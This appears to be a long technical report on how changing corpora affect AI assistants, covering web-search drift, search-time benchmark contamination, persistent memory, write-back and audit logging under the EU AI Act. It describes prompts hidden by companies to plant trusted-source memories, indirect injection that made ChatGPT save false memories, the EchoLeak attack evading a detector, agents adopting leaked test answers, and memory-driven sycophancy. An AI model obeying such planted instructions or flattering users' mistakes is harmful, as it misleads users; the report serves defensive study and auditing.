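A large new source can also appear all at once. Fortune (2025) reported that Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that xAI generates with AI, had 885,279 articles the day after it went online in October 2025. By late January 2026, the Guardian had found ChatGPT citing it on the Iranian government's links to a telecoms company and on the historian Richard Evans, according to Engadget's *Report reveals that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 model cites Grokipedia*. Heise's *ChatGPT uses Grokipedia* also mentions Claude, and The Verge's *ChatGPT isn't the only chatbot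 pulling answers from Elon Musk's Grokipedia* adds Google's AI products but calls Grokipedia a minor source overall.

Heise notes that people had already found inaccuracies in Grokipedia, though citing it isn't an error in itself. Someone who checked ChatGPT's sources in September 2025 could not have found Grokipedia among them. A provider could stop citations of Grokipedia by blocking one domain. Blocking the Pravda network takes constant work because it has about 150 domains and can register more.

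The hot-dog page had no competitors, and the Grokipedia citations appeared on obscure or sensitive subjects, as Rahul M (2026) points out in *Is Wikipedia's End Near?*. A deployer can therefore expect problems first with questions that few pages answer. A test set built from common questions may contain hardly any such questions.

### Where a search can change

Between the web page and the model, a change can happen in five places:

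| Layer | Example of a change | What the deployer may see |
|---|---|---|
| Page | someone adds a comment to a thread | the same address as before |
| Crawler, which collects pages for the index | a site blocks it | a shorter extract, or an old one |
| Ranking | the search engine reorders its results | different sources |
| Query rewriting | the agent turns the question into different search terms | nothing, if the provider hides the searches |
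| Source filters | the provider blocks or admits a site | a source disappears or appears |

Reddit blocks simple automated requests, so the agents in Zhang and colleagues' main test received a snippet of about 25 words instead of the whole thread. If Reddit lifted that block, the same agents would read much more of each thread, even though the pages, the ranking and the model had not changed. Search indexes also lag behind the web, so an assistant may keep repeating an error for some time after the page is corrected.

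A deployer that uses a provider's built-in search may not be able to separate these layers from the model. Braintrust (2026), a company that sells testing tools, gave several models identical results from one outside search service, but it tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's built-in search together with the model. OpenRouter's *BrowseComp* keeps the model fixed and varies the search engine, the request format and the search budget. This measures the search's effect well, but a deployer can copy it only if the provider lets deployers change the search engine.

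Measuring excess answer churn is also harder on the web. Ning and Li could query the old and new snapshots side by side, but the team can't query the web as it was on an earlier day, so it has to save the first day's repeated answers for later comparison. Agents also write different searches each time they run, so answers from the same day may disagree a lot.

### When the test answers are online

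Researchers often publish their test questions and answers, so an agent that takes a test with web access may find the answers online. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, tested three agents from the search company Perplexity and looked for copies of the tests on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets. The agents retrieved such a copy for about 3.4% of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set written by experts, and for about 1% of SimpleQA, a set of factual questions. In one case, an agent dropped the answer it had worked out and gave the leaked one.

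When Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15%. If that means percentage points, the overall score on Humanity's Last Exam would change by only about half a point. Han and colleagues think even a 1% difference can change the ranking of the leading models. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, so the size of the problem depends on the search tool. Other sites also host test answers, and checking only for Hugging Face addresses will miss them.

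*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore used a language model to check the text of the pages that agents retrieved while answering six medical tests. The open agent Tongyi Deep Research found the answer online for 24% of the questions from MedMCQA, a set from Indian entrance exams, but for fewer than 3% of those from MedQA, which comes from US licensing exams. On MedMCQA, its working answer was right 19% of the time at the step where it found the leaked answer and 79% of the time one step later.

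Wang and colleagues conclude that contamination can raise scores by up to 4%, which is probably too high. The figure matches a gap in their results on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, where the agent scored 24.8% on the full set and 20.8% on the 77 questions for which no search returned a web address linked to test material. But their detector found an explicit leaked answer for only three of the 149 questions, and three questions can add at most two points to the score. The rest of the gap may arise because the 77 questions were harder than the other 72.

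Frequent leaks don't always change the score much. For 60 of 100 MedQA questions, Gemini Deep Research visited a page that contained both the question and its answer. Yet it scored 99% with search and 97% without, so the leaks can't have added much.

Search is meant to find facts online, so finding one isn't cheating in itself. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports a check of 513 questions from MMLU, a broad exam for language models. A web search returned the correct answer for 25.3% of them, but only 13.8% met a stricter standard for contamination, which also required much of the question's own wording to appear.

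For a safety assessor, the main problem is comparing test runs from different dates. If someone posts the answers online between two runs, an unchanged model may score higher on the second, and the assessor could mistake this for a gain in ability.

### What system cards record

AI companies publish system cards, documents that describe a model and its test results. Some of these results come from BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the live web. (BrowseComp-Plus, which Chen and colleagues used to compare retrievers, has a fixed corpus.)

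Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6 shows that such results may need correcting. On 6 March, 17 days after the card's date, Anthropic lowered one BrowseComp score from 74.72% to 74.01% because a better check had found nine more answers that the model had reached in an unintended way. Anthropic marked these answers wrong without rerunning the questions. For a multi-agent version of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic extended its list of blocked sites and reran 11 suspect questions. Eight answers were still correct, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

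The corrections are small, and Anthropic deserves credit for publishing them. It also prints the blocklist it used for Humanity's Last Exam in an appendix to the Sonnet card, so other testers can apply the same filter. But they can't tell from the blocklist which of the remaining pages the search could return on the day of the test.

Other published descriptions of browsing conditions are shorter. Steel's *BrowseComp*, a table of published scores, lists "Search + Python + Browse" for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and a reasoning effort of "xhigh" for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. For Claude Opus 4.8, it lists the tools, the effort setting and the use of a single agent. None of these entries includes the search engine, the date or the state of the index. Steel is a third party, so the companies' own documents may contain more detail.

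Safety tests with web access need the same details as these capability tests. Yu and colleagues found that agents with search tools refused fewer harmful requests than the same models alone. If a card reports a refusal rate for a model that can browse, a deployer needs to know what the search returned during the test. The card could give the date of each run, the search provider and the filters, and the company could keep the searches and the text they returned. Another team could then repeat the test with the same search results, even after the web had changed.

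### What a deployer can do

A deployer can restrict the sites, save copies of them, or accept the live web and watch the answers. Each measure has a different cost:

| Measure | Cost in freshness | Cost in coverage | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowlist of approved sites | none for those sites | every other site | bad edits on approved sites |
| Cached copies | answers are as old as the copy | everything the team didn't save | errors already in the copy |
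| Dated test runs | none | none | changes after the test |
| Continuous probe questions | none | none | subjects that no probe covers |

An allowlist suits a narrow subject with a few trustworthy publishers, such as drug safety. An assistant that recommends restaurants needs a much wider range of sources, so its deployer might block a few sites instead. When Zhang and colleagues blocked eight sites with user-written content, the number of sources Co-STORM used per question fell from 12.5 to 10.2, and it did no extra searches to replace them. A model's rating of the reports fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, but Zhang and colleagues warn that the rating is not very sensitive to the choice of sources. Blocking also removes genuine first-hand advice. A blocklist would have allowed Grokipedia on its first day, while an allowlist would have excluded it until someone approved it.

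Limiting searches to an allowlist of sources doesn't make a test safe from leaked answers. Wang and colleagues tested Valyu, an agent that appears to search curated sources such as PubMed, a database of medical papers. It found none of the answers to 100 MedQA questions, but its leakage rate was 78% on a test built from PubMed articles.

A deployer can cache copies of web pages and treat them as a private collection, pinning them and putting them through the release test described earlier. If the deployer refreshes the cache weekly, each copy is up to seven days old, and three and a half days old on average. That delay is fine for a returns policy but too long for a drug recall. The assistant could use the cache for most questions and check the regulator's recall page live.

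A search engine's date filter is not a good substitute for saved copies. Han and colleagues note that Perplexity's filter depends on page information that may be missing. A page with an old publication date may also contain new text. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* that such filters are not good enough for tests meant to use only information from before a certain date. They recommend stronger safeguards or frozen, time-stamped copies of the web.

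Running a test and recording its date doesn't burden users, and it gives the deployer a baseline to compare with later answers. But Germain's page changed answers within a day, so a test from last month is weak evidence about today's answers.

Probe questions are a fixed set that the deployer asks the live system on a schedule. Asking 100 questions five times a day means paying for 500 answers a day, but the repeats make an altered page easier to detect. If the page puts an invented product into 30.7% of answers to a probe, which was Co-STORM's average rate, a single answer would probably not mention the product, but at least one of five independent answers would mention it 84% of the time.

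Someone still has to notice the product among hundreds of answers. A score for overall similarity won't help much, because Zhang and colleagues found that the altered reports closely resembled the originals. Altered and clean reports on the same question were more alike than clean reports on different questions about one subject. The software should instead list the names, numbers and sources in each answer and flag any new ones for a person to check.

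The probes should include obscure questions that matter to users, and questions whose correct answer is that no such thing exists. The deployer should keep the questions and answers private so that they don't become search results. It can also measure the delay in the search without planting anything, by asking the assistant about the shop's opening hours every hour after they change until the answer is right.

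If a probe turns up a false claim and the deployer's search tool has a filter, the deployer can block the page at once. Without a filter, the deployer can use cached copies for the affected questions or turn off web search for them until the publisher or the search company fixes the problem.

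## Memory in AI assistants as a corpus for each user

Persistent memory, which carries information from one conversation to the next, gives each user a separate corpus, whereas assistants that search the live web all draw on the same web. The assistant's software writes most of each user's corpus, using whatever the user types or asks the assistant to read.

### What assistants store

OpenAI's June 2026 announcement, *Dreaming*, describes how ChatGPT's memory has changed. In April 2024, ChatGPT began saving short notes when a user gave a strong cue, such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July". A year later, OpenAI added a background process that writes memories from past chats without being asked. The 2026 version relies on this process and also revises old memories, so that a planned trip is later recorded as a past one.

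According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, the assistant may also use a user's files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the plan and region. It may use memories to write web search queries too, so two people who ask the same question can get different search results.

Claude saves memories as separate topics during a chat. On paid plans it can also search past chats, and Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes this search as RAG. By default, memory is on for individual users and off for most organisations.

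For user $u$, whose memories form the corpus $K_u$, the formula for an answer becomes

$$a_u = G(q, R(q, K_u))$$

Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *PersistBench* that assistants usually put all of a user's memories into the prompt at the start of each conversation. In that case, $R(q, K_u) = K_u$. No memory can be missed the way the shop's chunk about faulty goods was, but irrelevant memories are always included. OpenAI now describes a more selective method, in which ChatGPT looks for relevant context when this is likely to improve the answer.

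OpenAI illustrates the effect with a user who asks for takeaway food that is still open. ChatGPT recommends all-night restaurants in Singapore if its memory of the Singapore trip is outdated, and places near the user's home in California if the memory has been updated. Two users of the same model version can get answers that differ just as much, and neither will see the other's answer.

### Agreeing with the user

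A wrong city is easier to notice than sycophancy, where a model agrees with or flatters the user at the expense of accuracy.

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of real conversations between 38 US students and GPT 4.1 Mini, with about 90 queries per student. They distilled each student's conversations into a memory profile. Then they asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts. They had adapted these from Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They counted a response as sycophantic if it didn't suggest the user had done anything wrong.

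| Model | Sycophantic responses, no context | Change with past conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |

The changes are regression estimates, so adding them to the first column gives only rough totals. Gemini's total would be about 75%. For three of the models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the full conversations it came from.

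One possible reason is that the profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, while the conversations did not. Jain and colleagues also built the profiles themselves, because they couldn't access commercial assistants' memory features through the providers' APIs. Those features may work better or worse than the profiles they built.

In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) tested Mem0, MemOS and Zep, three commercial memory systems that developers can attach to a language model. They simulated conversations in which a user expressed a plausible but mistaken belief, then asked the model a multiple-choice question on the subject. The table gives the share of questions on which GPT-5.2 was right without any context but switched to the user's wrong answer.

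| What the model received | Science and medicine | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| the question only, asked again | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| the whole conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| memories from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| memories from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| memories from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |

The moral questions had two possible answers and a strong consensus about which was right. With Mem0, GPT-5.2's accuracy on them fell to 55.7%, barely better than guessing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 switched its answer on 1.6% of them when it had the whole conversation and on 40.2% with Mem0.

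Bensal and colleagues trace most of this to what the memory systems keep. Mem0 mainly saves the user's statements, so it keeps the mistake but not the assistant's correction. When the simulated assistant disputed the user's mistake instead of supporting it, the rate on moral questions fell only from 43.7% to 42.1% with Mem0, but from 24.8% to 15.7% with Zep, which seems to keep some of what the assistant says. When the user admitted the mistake, Mem0's rate fell to 6.9%.

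They also varied the instructions separately from the content. With minimal instructions, the rate on moral questions was 12.6% for the whole conversation and 27.7% for the memories. With the usual memory instructions, these rates rose to 21.4% and 31.2%. Instructions to personalise raised the rate, as Jain and colleagues suspected, but what the system stored had a larger effect.

The effect may be weaker for real users. Mem0 returned only 1.3 memories per moral question on average, so the mistake appeared with almost no other memories. Someone who has used an assistant for a year may have hundreds of harmless memories.

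Pulipaka and colleagues gave 18 models sets of four to 16 invented memories and asked questions that called for a neutral answer. For the median model, the user's stored beliefs distorted the answer in 97.8% of cases. In a second set of questions, memories from an unrelated part of the user's life affected the answer in 53% of cases.

These rates don't show how often models fail in ordinary use, because Pulipaka and colleagues searched for combinations that make models fail and counted a case as failed if any of three responses failed. The rates are more useful for comparing models. GPT-5.2 failed on 59% of the belief questions and 4% of the unrelated-memory questions, while Claude Opus 4.5 failed on 87.5% and 18%. But GPT-5.2 failed to make full use of helpful memories in 23% of cases, compared with 2% for Claude Opus 4.5.

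### Recommendations planted by companies

A false memory can come from an outside document as well as from the user. In 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that text in such a document could make ChatGPT save one. This is indirect prompt injection with a longer-lasting effect, because the memory remains after the user closes the document.

By 2026, ordinary businesses were trying something similar as marketing. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that its researchers had found, over 60 days, 50 different prompts meant to make assistants remember a company as a trusted source or recommend it in future. The prompts came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance, and one sold security products. The companies had hidden the prompts behind buttons that offered an AI summary of a page.

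Microsoft counted attempts to change an assistant's memory but didn't report how many succeeded. Success varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases Microsoft could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported earlier. Its defences for Copilot include filtering known attacks, separating the user's instructions from outside content, and letting users see and delete memories.

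Planted memories are hard to filter out because people do sometimes ask an assistant to remember a favourite source. A planted memory can look exactly like a genuine preference, and the difference is who wrote the request. Users may also fail to connect a later recommendation with the action that planted the memory. In a hypothetical example from Microsoft, a finance chief clicks a summary button and, weeks later, when he has forgotten the click, the assistant strongly recommends one cloud supplier.

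Planted trust can also extend to content the company didn't intend. An assistant that treats a whole website as reliable may trust the comments that strangers post there, which were already a weak point in web search.

### Answers that become documents

Some systems write to a corpus that all their users share. In write-back, a system stores its own answers as new documents and can retrieve them for later questions. *Bidirectional RAG* (Chinthala, 2025) compared a system without write-back, one that stored every answer, and one that stored only answers that passed three checks. To pass, an answer had to agree with the retrieved documents, cite documents that the search had returned, and differ enough from what was already in the corpus.

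| System | Questions with a relevant document | Documents added | Citation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| no write-back | 20.33% | 0 | 58.26% |
| stores answers that pass the checks | 40.58% | 140 | 33.03% |
| stores every answer | 70.50% | 500 | 16.75% |

The first column doesn't measure correct answers, which weakens Chinthala's case for the middle row as a safe compromise. It counts a document as relevant if its vector is close enough to the question's, and a stored answer to a similar question can easily meet that test even if it is wrong. On three of the four question sets, the system without write-back found no relevant document for any test question, so all the gain there must have come from the system's own answers. Citation quality also fell by almost half.

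This small study has a single author and used a language model with three billion parameters. Its results varied widely, with an average of 40.58% and a standard deviation of 28.54 points. The study shows that write-back fills a corpus quickly, but gives little reason to think that the checks make write-back safe.

A wrong answer to the shop's kettle question could pass the checks. After the Christmas page displaces the page on electrical goods, the assistant answers "thirty days" and cites the general returns page. The answer passes the first two checks because it agrees with a retrieved document and cites it correctly. It also passes the third if its wording is new enough. Because it mentions a faulty kettle, it may then outrank the page on electrical goods the next time someone asks. Customers could therefore still get the wrong answer after the shop deletes the Christmas page.

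A team that wants write-back should therefore label every stored answer as machine-written and record the chunks and snapshot it came from. If a snapshot turns out to be bad, the team can remove all the answers that came from it.

The same loop can occur in private memories. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) is a benchmark for personal agents that can save a user's claim to long-term memory and reuse it later.

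### Testing when every user has a different corpus

The release test described earlier compares an old snapshot with a new one before users get the new one. With memory, the corpus changes while the user is talking or a background process is running, and nobody approves the new version. The provider would also have to read private conversations to know what it was testing. It couldn't test every possible memory either, because even 30 yes-or-no facts have more than a billion combinations.

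A provider can test the software that writes and selects memories by running the old and new versions on the same conversations before release. A change to this software affects every user at once. When Anthropic recently moved its users to a new memory system, it gave advice to anyone who thought Claude had forgotten something in the move.

The obvious way to run such a test is with **synthetic users**. The provider invents people with different jobs, beliefs and histories, and asks the same questions on behalf of each. It can do this without reading anyone's private chats, and Bensal and colleagues have shown that the method finds real differences between products. However, even a large test can miss a failure that affects many people. If a provider tests 3,000 synthetic users and gets no dangerous answers, then by the $3/n$ rule the true rate is probably below 0.1%, provided that the invented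 users resemble real ones. A rate just under that limit would still affect nearly 100,000 people in a population of 100 million users.

**Tests with memory on and off** can show whether memory caused a problem. The provider treats the two settings as two snapshots and calculates excess answer churn. Memory should change some answers, though. A question about the safe dose of a painkiller should get a different answer if the user has told the assistant about a liver disease, but not if the user has said that doctors exaggerate risks. Testers therefore have to write down in advance which memories should matter. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) tests this distinction with tasks on whether an agent should ignore a memory, limit its influence, update it or use it. *OP-Bench* (2026) adds questions about things the user never said, to check whether the assistant wrongly confirms them.

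Providers should use such tests to measure accuracy as well as usefulness. OpenAI's *Dreaming* lists three goals for good memory: carrying useful context forward, following preferences and staying current. An assistant could meet all three and still agree with a user's mistakes.

Users can compare answers to an important question with and without memory, but they first have to suspect that memory is affecting the answer. ChatGPT offers temporary chats without personalisation, and Claude lets users pause memory.

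**Limits on what the software may save** take effect before any harm occurs. By default, Claude doesn't store sensitive subjects such as health, religion or politics, and it never stores some details, such as financial account numbers, even on request. These rules mainly protect privacy, and they would not stop Claude from saving a user's mistaken belief about engineering or a planted recommendation for a supplier. A rule against saving anything at the request of an outside page would address planted recommendations more directly.

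The format of memories also affects an assistant's answers. When Bensal and colleagues replaced Mem0's extracted memories with short summaries of both sides of the conversation, the rate on moral questions fell from 41.0% to 12.8%, and accuracy on a separate recall test rose from 73.6% to 75.7%. A warning that memories might be mistaken reduced the rate only to 26.5%. Bensal and colleagues don't recommend the summaries for real products yet, because their version can't reconcile new information with old summaries, so contradictions would build up.

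Filtering memories when they are used is cruder. Pulipaka and colleagues tried including only memories whose vectors were close to the question's vector. The strictest filter cut failures on belief questions from 88% to 14%, but it also raised failures to use helpful memories from 20% to 97%.

**A visible history with rollback** would let the user see when each memory appeared and what it came from, then go back to the state before a bad one. Current products offer only parts of this. OpenAI warns that its memory summary leaves things out and that the sources listed under an answer may not include everything that shaped it. It mentions a version history for saved memories on some plans. Claude lists all its memories and lets the user edit each one, but a full reset is permanent. In both products, deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete the memories that came from it, so someone who deletes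 a suspicious conversation may leave a planted memory in place. A complete history would also preserve things the user wanted to delete, so a provider would have to decide whether recovery or deletion takes priority.

The owner of a company account can't view an employee's Claude memories directly. Data exports include them, but Anthropic doesn't log employees' edits, so the owner can't use an export made today to tell which memories influenced an answer in March.

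A deployer can avoid most of these problems in high-risk work by turning memory off. OpenAI disables its improved memory by default in ChatGPT for Healthcare, and Anthropic doesn't offer memory to organisations with agreements under HIPAA, the US health privacy law. These restrictions seem meant to protect data, but they also mean that two nurses who ask the same question start from the same corpus, which the hospital can test.

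## Logging what was retrieved so that a past answer can be explained

Asking an old question again may not explain the old answer if the corpus has changed since. Suppose a customer complains in March that a shop's assistant told her in January she had thirty days to return a faulty kettle. The assistant took that figure from the shop's Christmas page, which the shop deleted in February. An investigator asks the assistant the same question, gets "two years", and may conclude that the customer misread the answer.

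To explain a past answer, an investigator needs a log that the system wrote when it produced the answer. She may want to show what the model saw, replay the answer, or find out which document caused it. These aims require different records, so a log that is sufficient for one may not help with the others.

### What Copilot's audit records contain

Microsoft publicly documents in detail the audit records for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant that EchoLeak exploited. The system writes a record whenever an employee uses Copilot, and administrators search the records in Purview, Microsoft's compliance software.

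The most useful field for an investigator is AccessedResources, which lists the files, emails and other items that Copilot accessed for the request. According to Microsoft, each entry can include the item's identifier, name, location and sensitivity label, what Copilot did with it, and whether a policy blocked the access. It can also show whether Microsoft's software detected an injected instruction in the item. A negative result is weak evidence that the item contained no such instruction, because the EchoLeak attack got past Microsoft's detector.

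Other questions lead the investigator to other places:

| Question | Where to look | What may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked, when and in which app? | audit record | the device |
| Which items did Copilot access? | AccessedResources | the passage, its rank and score, the file's version, any Teams transcript |
| What did the user ask, and what did Copilot answer? | a hidden folder in the user's mailbox | anything a retention policy has already deleted |
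| What did Copilot search the web for? | log of web queries | the text of the pages |
| Which model answered? | audit record | the version, if the field is empty |

If Copilot read an 80-page staff handbook, the audit record can identify the handbook but not the paragraph that reached the model. It also doesn't show whether someone has edited the handbook since.

Even the list of items can be incomplete. Microsoft's *Copilot interaction events overview* shows two sample records from December 2023. In one, a user worked with Copilot in Word on a file about elephants, but AccessedResources is empty and the file appears only in a separate field that records where the user was working. The other lists one document and a model name, with no model version. Newer records may be fuller, but an investigator should check both fields. In 2025, Microsoft fixed a flaw that had left some file accesses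 out of the records, according to Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025).

An organisation can keep the old text of a file by turning on a retention label for files that people share or reference. Microsoft says this preserves the version that Copilot used, even if someone later edits or deletes the original. But Microsoft says on another page that Copilot Chat can preserve only the files a user refers to, and not yet those that Copilot itself returns, which are the ones an investigator mostly wants. An organisation that depends on this feature should test it by changing a file after Copilot has used it and then trying to recover the old version.

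### How long the records last

Microsoft keeps audit records from four services, including its email and file storage, for one year if the user has a high-end licence. It keeps all others, including Copilot's, for 180 days by default. With the right licences, an organisation can extend this to as much as ten years, but only for records created after it changes the policy. After an incident, the investigator should export the records at once.

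The text of prompts and responses has its own retention rules, which can be shorter. If an organisation sets Copilot chats to be deleted after 30 days, it will still have the audit records for most of the next five months, but the message numbers in them will refer to deleted messages. In *Copilot Retention Policies Cover for Interactions and Memory*, Redmond (2026) reported in October that Microsoft was extending its retention policies to Copilot's memory. That could help preserve what Copilot remembered, although an investigator would still need to know which memories were in a particular prompt.

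When a company discovers that a document was wrong, its investigators also need to find out which answers relied on it. Microsoft tells administrators who want to filter Copilot's records by AccessedResources to export the records and filter the file themselves. That is workable for one bad document, but slow if customers are acting on its contents in the meantime.

### The minimum record

A deployer that builds its own RAG system can log more than this. For each question, the log should hold at least the following, along with the time:

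| Field | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| User's question, and any rewritten query | checking whether the search looked for the right thing |
| Snapshot identifier | running the same search again |
| Chunk identifiers with content hashes | finding every answer that used a bad chunk, and detecting later edits |
| Ranks and scores | seeing how narrowly a chunk got in or missed |
| Text as shown to the model | showing what the model saw, even after the corpus has gone |
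| Prompt and model versions, with settings | replaying the answer |
| Output | checking a complaint against what the system really answered |

A content hash is a short fingerprint that software computes from a text. If an editor changes "thirty days" to "two years", the chunk may keep its identifier but its hash will change.

It is easy to forget to log the rewritten query. Microsoft gives the example of a user who mentions a possible acquisition and asks for a summary of a company's finances and strategy. Copilot turns this into two web searches, "Fabrikam strategy" and "Fabrikam financials". If the summary leaves out a lawsuit, an investigator can see from the queries that Copilot didn't search for one. In Copilot Chat, users can see these queries for only 24 hours, but Microsoft says that it logs every query and that administrators can link each one to its prompt and response.

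The log should keep the text that the model received, since this can differ from the stored chunk. Ning and Li's system passed on at most 1,200 characters of each document, so a qualification after that point never reached the model, even though it was in the corpus and the search result. The log should also keep the order of the chunks and the rest of the prompt, including earlier turns of the conversation and any memories.

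For the kettle question, a log of only the two chunks in the prompt would show the general returns page (A) and the Christmas page (D), but not that the page on faulty electrical goods (B) narrowly missed being included. The deployer should therefore log identifiers and scores for perhaps the top 20 chunks, including those the model never received. If the system has a reranker, the deployer should also log the order before and after reranking, to show whether the initial search or the reranker pushed a chunk out.

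### Replaying an answer

With the whole prompt and the model version, the investigator can run the prompt again, but she may not get the same words. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and at most settings the software picks one partly by chance. Each run therefore samples from a distribution of answers, $P(a \mid p)$, the probability of answer $a$ given prompt $p$.

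If she sends the logged prompt 100 times and gets "thirty days" 96 times, the customer received a typical answer, and other people who asked that month probably received it too. If she gets "thirty days" only twice, the customer was unlucky, and a release test with two repeats would almost certainly have missed the fault.

If none of the 100 replayed answers matches the logged one, the true rate of that answer is probably below 3%, by the $3/n$ rule. The log is still evidence that the system gave that answer, which may have been rare or produced under different conditions. Suzuki found that identical prompts led to different judgments on a different GPU model, so recording the random seed and the software settings isn't always enough to reproduce an answer.

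After a provider retires a hosted model, an investigator can still read the logged text but can't replay the prompt on that model. A newer model's answers would be evidence only about the newer model. The investigator should therefore run any replays she may need as soon as the complaint arrives.

### Finding the document that caused it

Citations are not a reliable substitute for a retrieval log, because the model writes them the same way it writes the rest of the answer. It can cite a page for something it learned in training, or use a page without citing it. In the kettle case, the general returns page would be an accurate citation for "thirty days", but it wouldn't lead anyone to the Christmas page.

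A better method is to take a document away and see whether the answer changes. If $p_{-d}$ is the logged prompt without document $d$, then the effect of $d$ on the answer is

$$E_d = P(a \mid p) - P(a \mid p_{-d})$$

Both probabilities come from repeated runs, so small differences may be chance. With invented numbers, the investigator's results might look like this:

| What she changes | Chunks the model receives | "Thirty days" in 100 answers |
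|---|---|---|
| nothing | A, D | 96 |
| takes A out of the prompt | D | 8 |
| takes D out of the prompt | A | 97 |
| takes D out of the corpus and searches again | A, B | 3 |
| takes A out of the corpus and searches again | D, B | 2 |

If she tests only the prompt, she will conclude that chunk A, the general rule, caused the mistake and that the Christmas page had no effect. But when she removes the Christmas page from the corpus and repeats the search, chunk B returns and the model answers correctly. The Christmas page caused the mistake by displacing chunk B, although its text did not affect the answer's wording. Removing chunk A from the corpus also fixes this answer, but the system would then lack the thirty-day rule for customers with ordinary goods. She therefore needs both kinds of test before she recommends a repair.

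She can run the tests on the prompt with the log alone, but she also needs the old snapshot of the index to run the searches. A deployer that has replaced its index without keeping the old one can't run those searches.

The method can fail when documents duplicate each other. If two pages contain the same false claim, removing only one changes nothing because the other still supplies it, so the investigator has to remove documents in groups. Eight chunks can be removed in 255 combinations. At 100 answers each, testing them all takes 25,500 runs, compared with 800 for removing one chunk at a time. A tool such as RAGForensics could first identify the texts that support the wrong answer, which would leave far fewer combinations to test.

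### What it costs to keep the text

Suppose a system answers one million questions a day and the model receives eight 1,200-byte chunks for each question. The log can store either the text of each chunk or a 64-byte pointer to it. The pointer has room for a 32-byte hash, an identifier, a rank and a score.

| What the log stores | Per day | After 184 days | Monthly cost at an assumed $0.02 per GB |
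|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 9.6 GB | 1.8 TB | about $35 |
| Pointers only | 0.5 GB | 94 GB | about $2 |

Pointers are nearly 19 times smaller, but once the snapshot is gone, nobody can use them to recover what the model saw. The hash could verify a copy found elsewhere, but it can't be turned back into text. Backups, a search index for the log, and the prompts and outputs would add to these costs. Even at ten times the price, a business that handles a million questions a day would save very little by discarding the text.

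A company with a stable private corpus can also store each distinct text once and log pointers to it. If the corpus has a million chunks and 1% change each day, the new text is only 12 MB a day. This saves less storage for an assistant that searches the live web, because it keeps retrieving new pages. The deployer also has no other copy of those pages to go back to.

Confidentiality is probably a bigger problem than storage. A full-text log collects passages from salary files, medical notes and legal advice in one place, where an engineer who could not open the original files might read them. Microsoft lets only people with a particular role view the text of prompts and responses. A deployer could similarly give engineers the pointers and scores for everyday fault-finding and require approval to open the text. The deployer also needs a way to remove personal data from the log when the law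 requires it, and should record each removal so that a later investigator doesn't mistake the gap for a fault.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires logging for high-risk AI systems. These include systems used to rank job applicants, assess creditworthiness or triage emergency patients, and AI in some regulated products, including many medical devices. The shop's returns assistant isn't high-risk, and neither is Copilot when an employee uses it to summarise emails.

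| Provision | Who must act | Systems | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 12(1) and (2) | provider | all high-risk | build in automatic logging of events that help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use |
| Article 12(3) | provider | remote biometric identification | make the system log the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result |
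| Article 19 | provider | all high-risk | keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| Article 26(6) | deployer | all high-risk | keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

The provider is the organisation that develops the system or puts its name on it. Both retention periods must also suit the system's purpose, so six months may be too short. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change these periods. Financial institutions keep these logs with the records that financial law already requires.

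These duties were due to begin in August 2026 for the listed uses, which include remote biometric identification. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market before those dates mostly come under the duties only if their design changes significantly, though systems for public authorities have a separate deadline.

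An organisation that used Copilot for a high-risk purpose and relied on the 180-day default would delete its audit records one to four days before the six-month minimum is up, because six months last between 181 and 184 days.

Article 12(3) comes closest to requiring a record of the corpus. It covers remote biometric identification, in which software compares, for example, a face from a camera with a database of known people. A match depends on who was in the database at the time. The Act requires the log to include "the reference database" but doesn't specify whether its name is enough. A police force that logged only the name of a watchlist couldn't later show whether a particular person was on it when the search was run, so the log should also identify the version.

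The Act has no equivalent rule for the documents a hiring assistant retrieves. Article 12 requires traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose of the system". For a RAG system, a record of only the questions and answers probably falls short of that, though a provider could argue that it is enough. If the assistant rejects an applicant because it retrieved last year's job requirements, a log without the retrieved text would show the rejection but not the outdated document that caused it.

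## A clinical guideline assistant and updates approved in advance

A log can show that an outdated document caused a wrong answer, but only after someone has received it. Medical regulators try to prevent harm by reviewing a device before doctors use it. This is harder for an assistant that answers from clinical guidelines, because the guidelines may change a month after the review.

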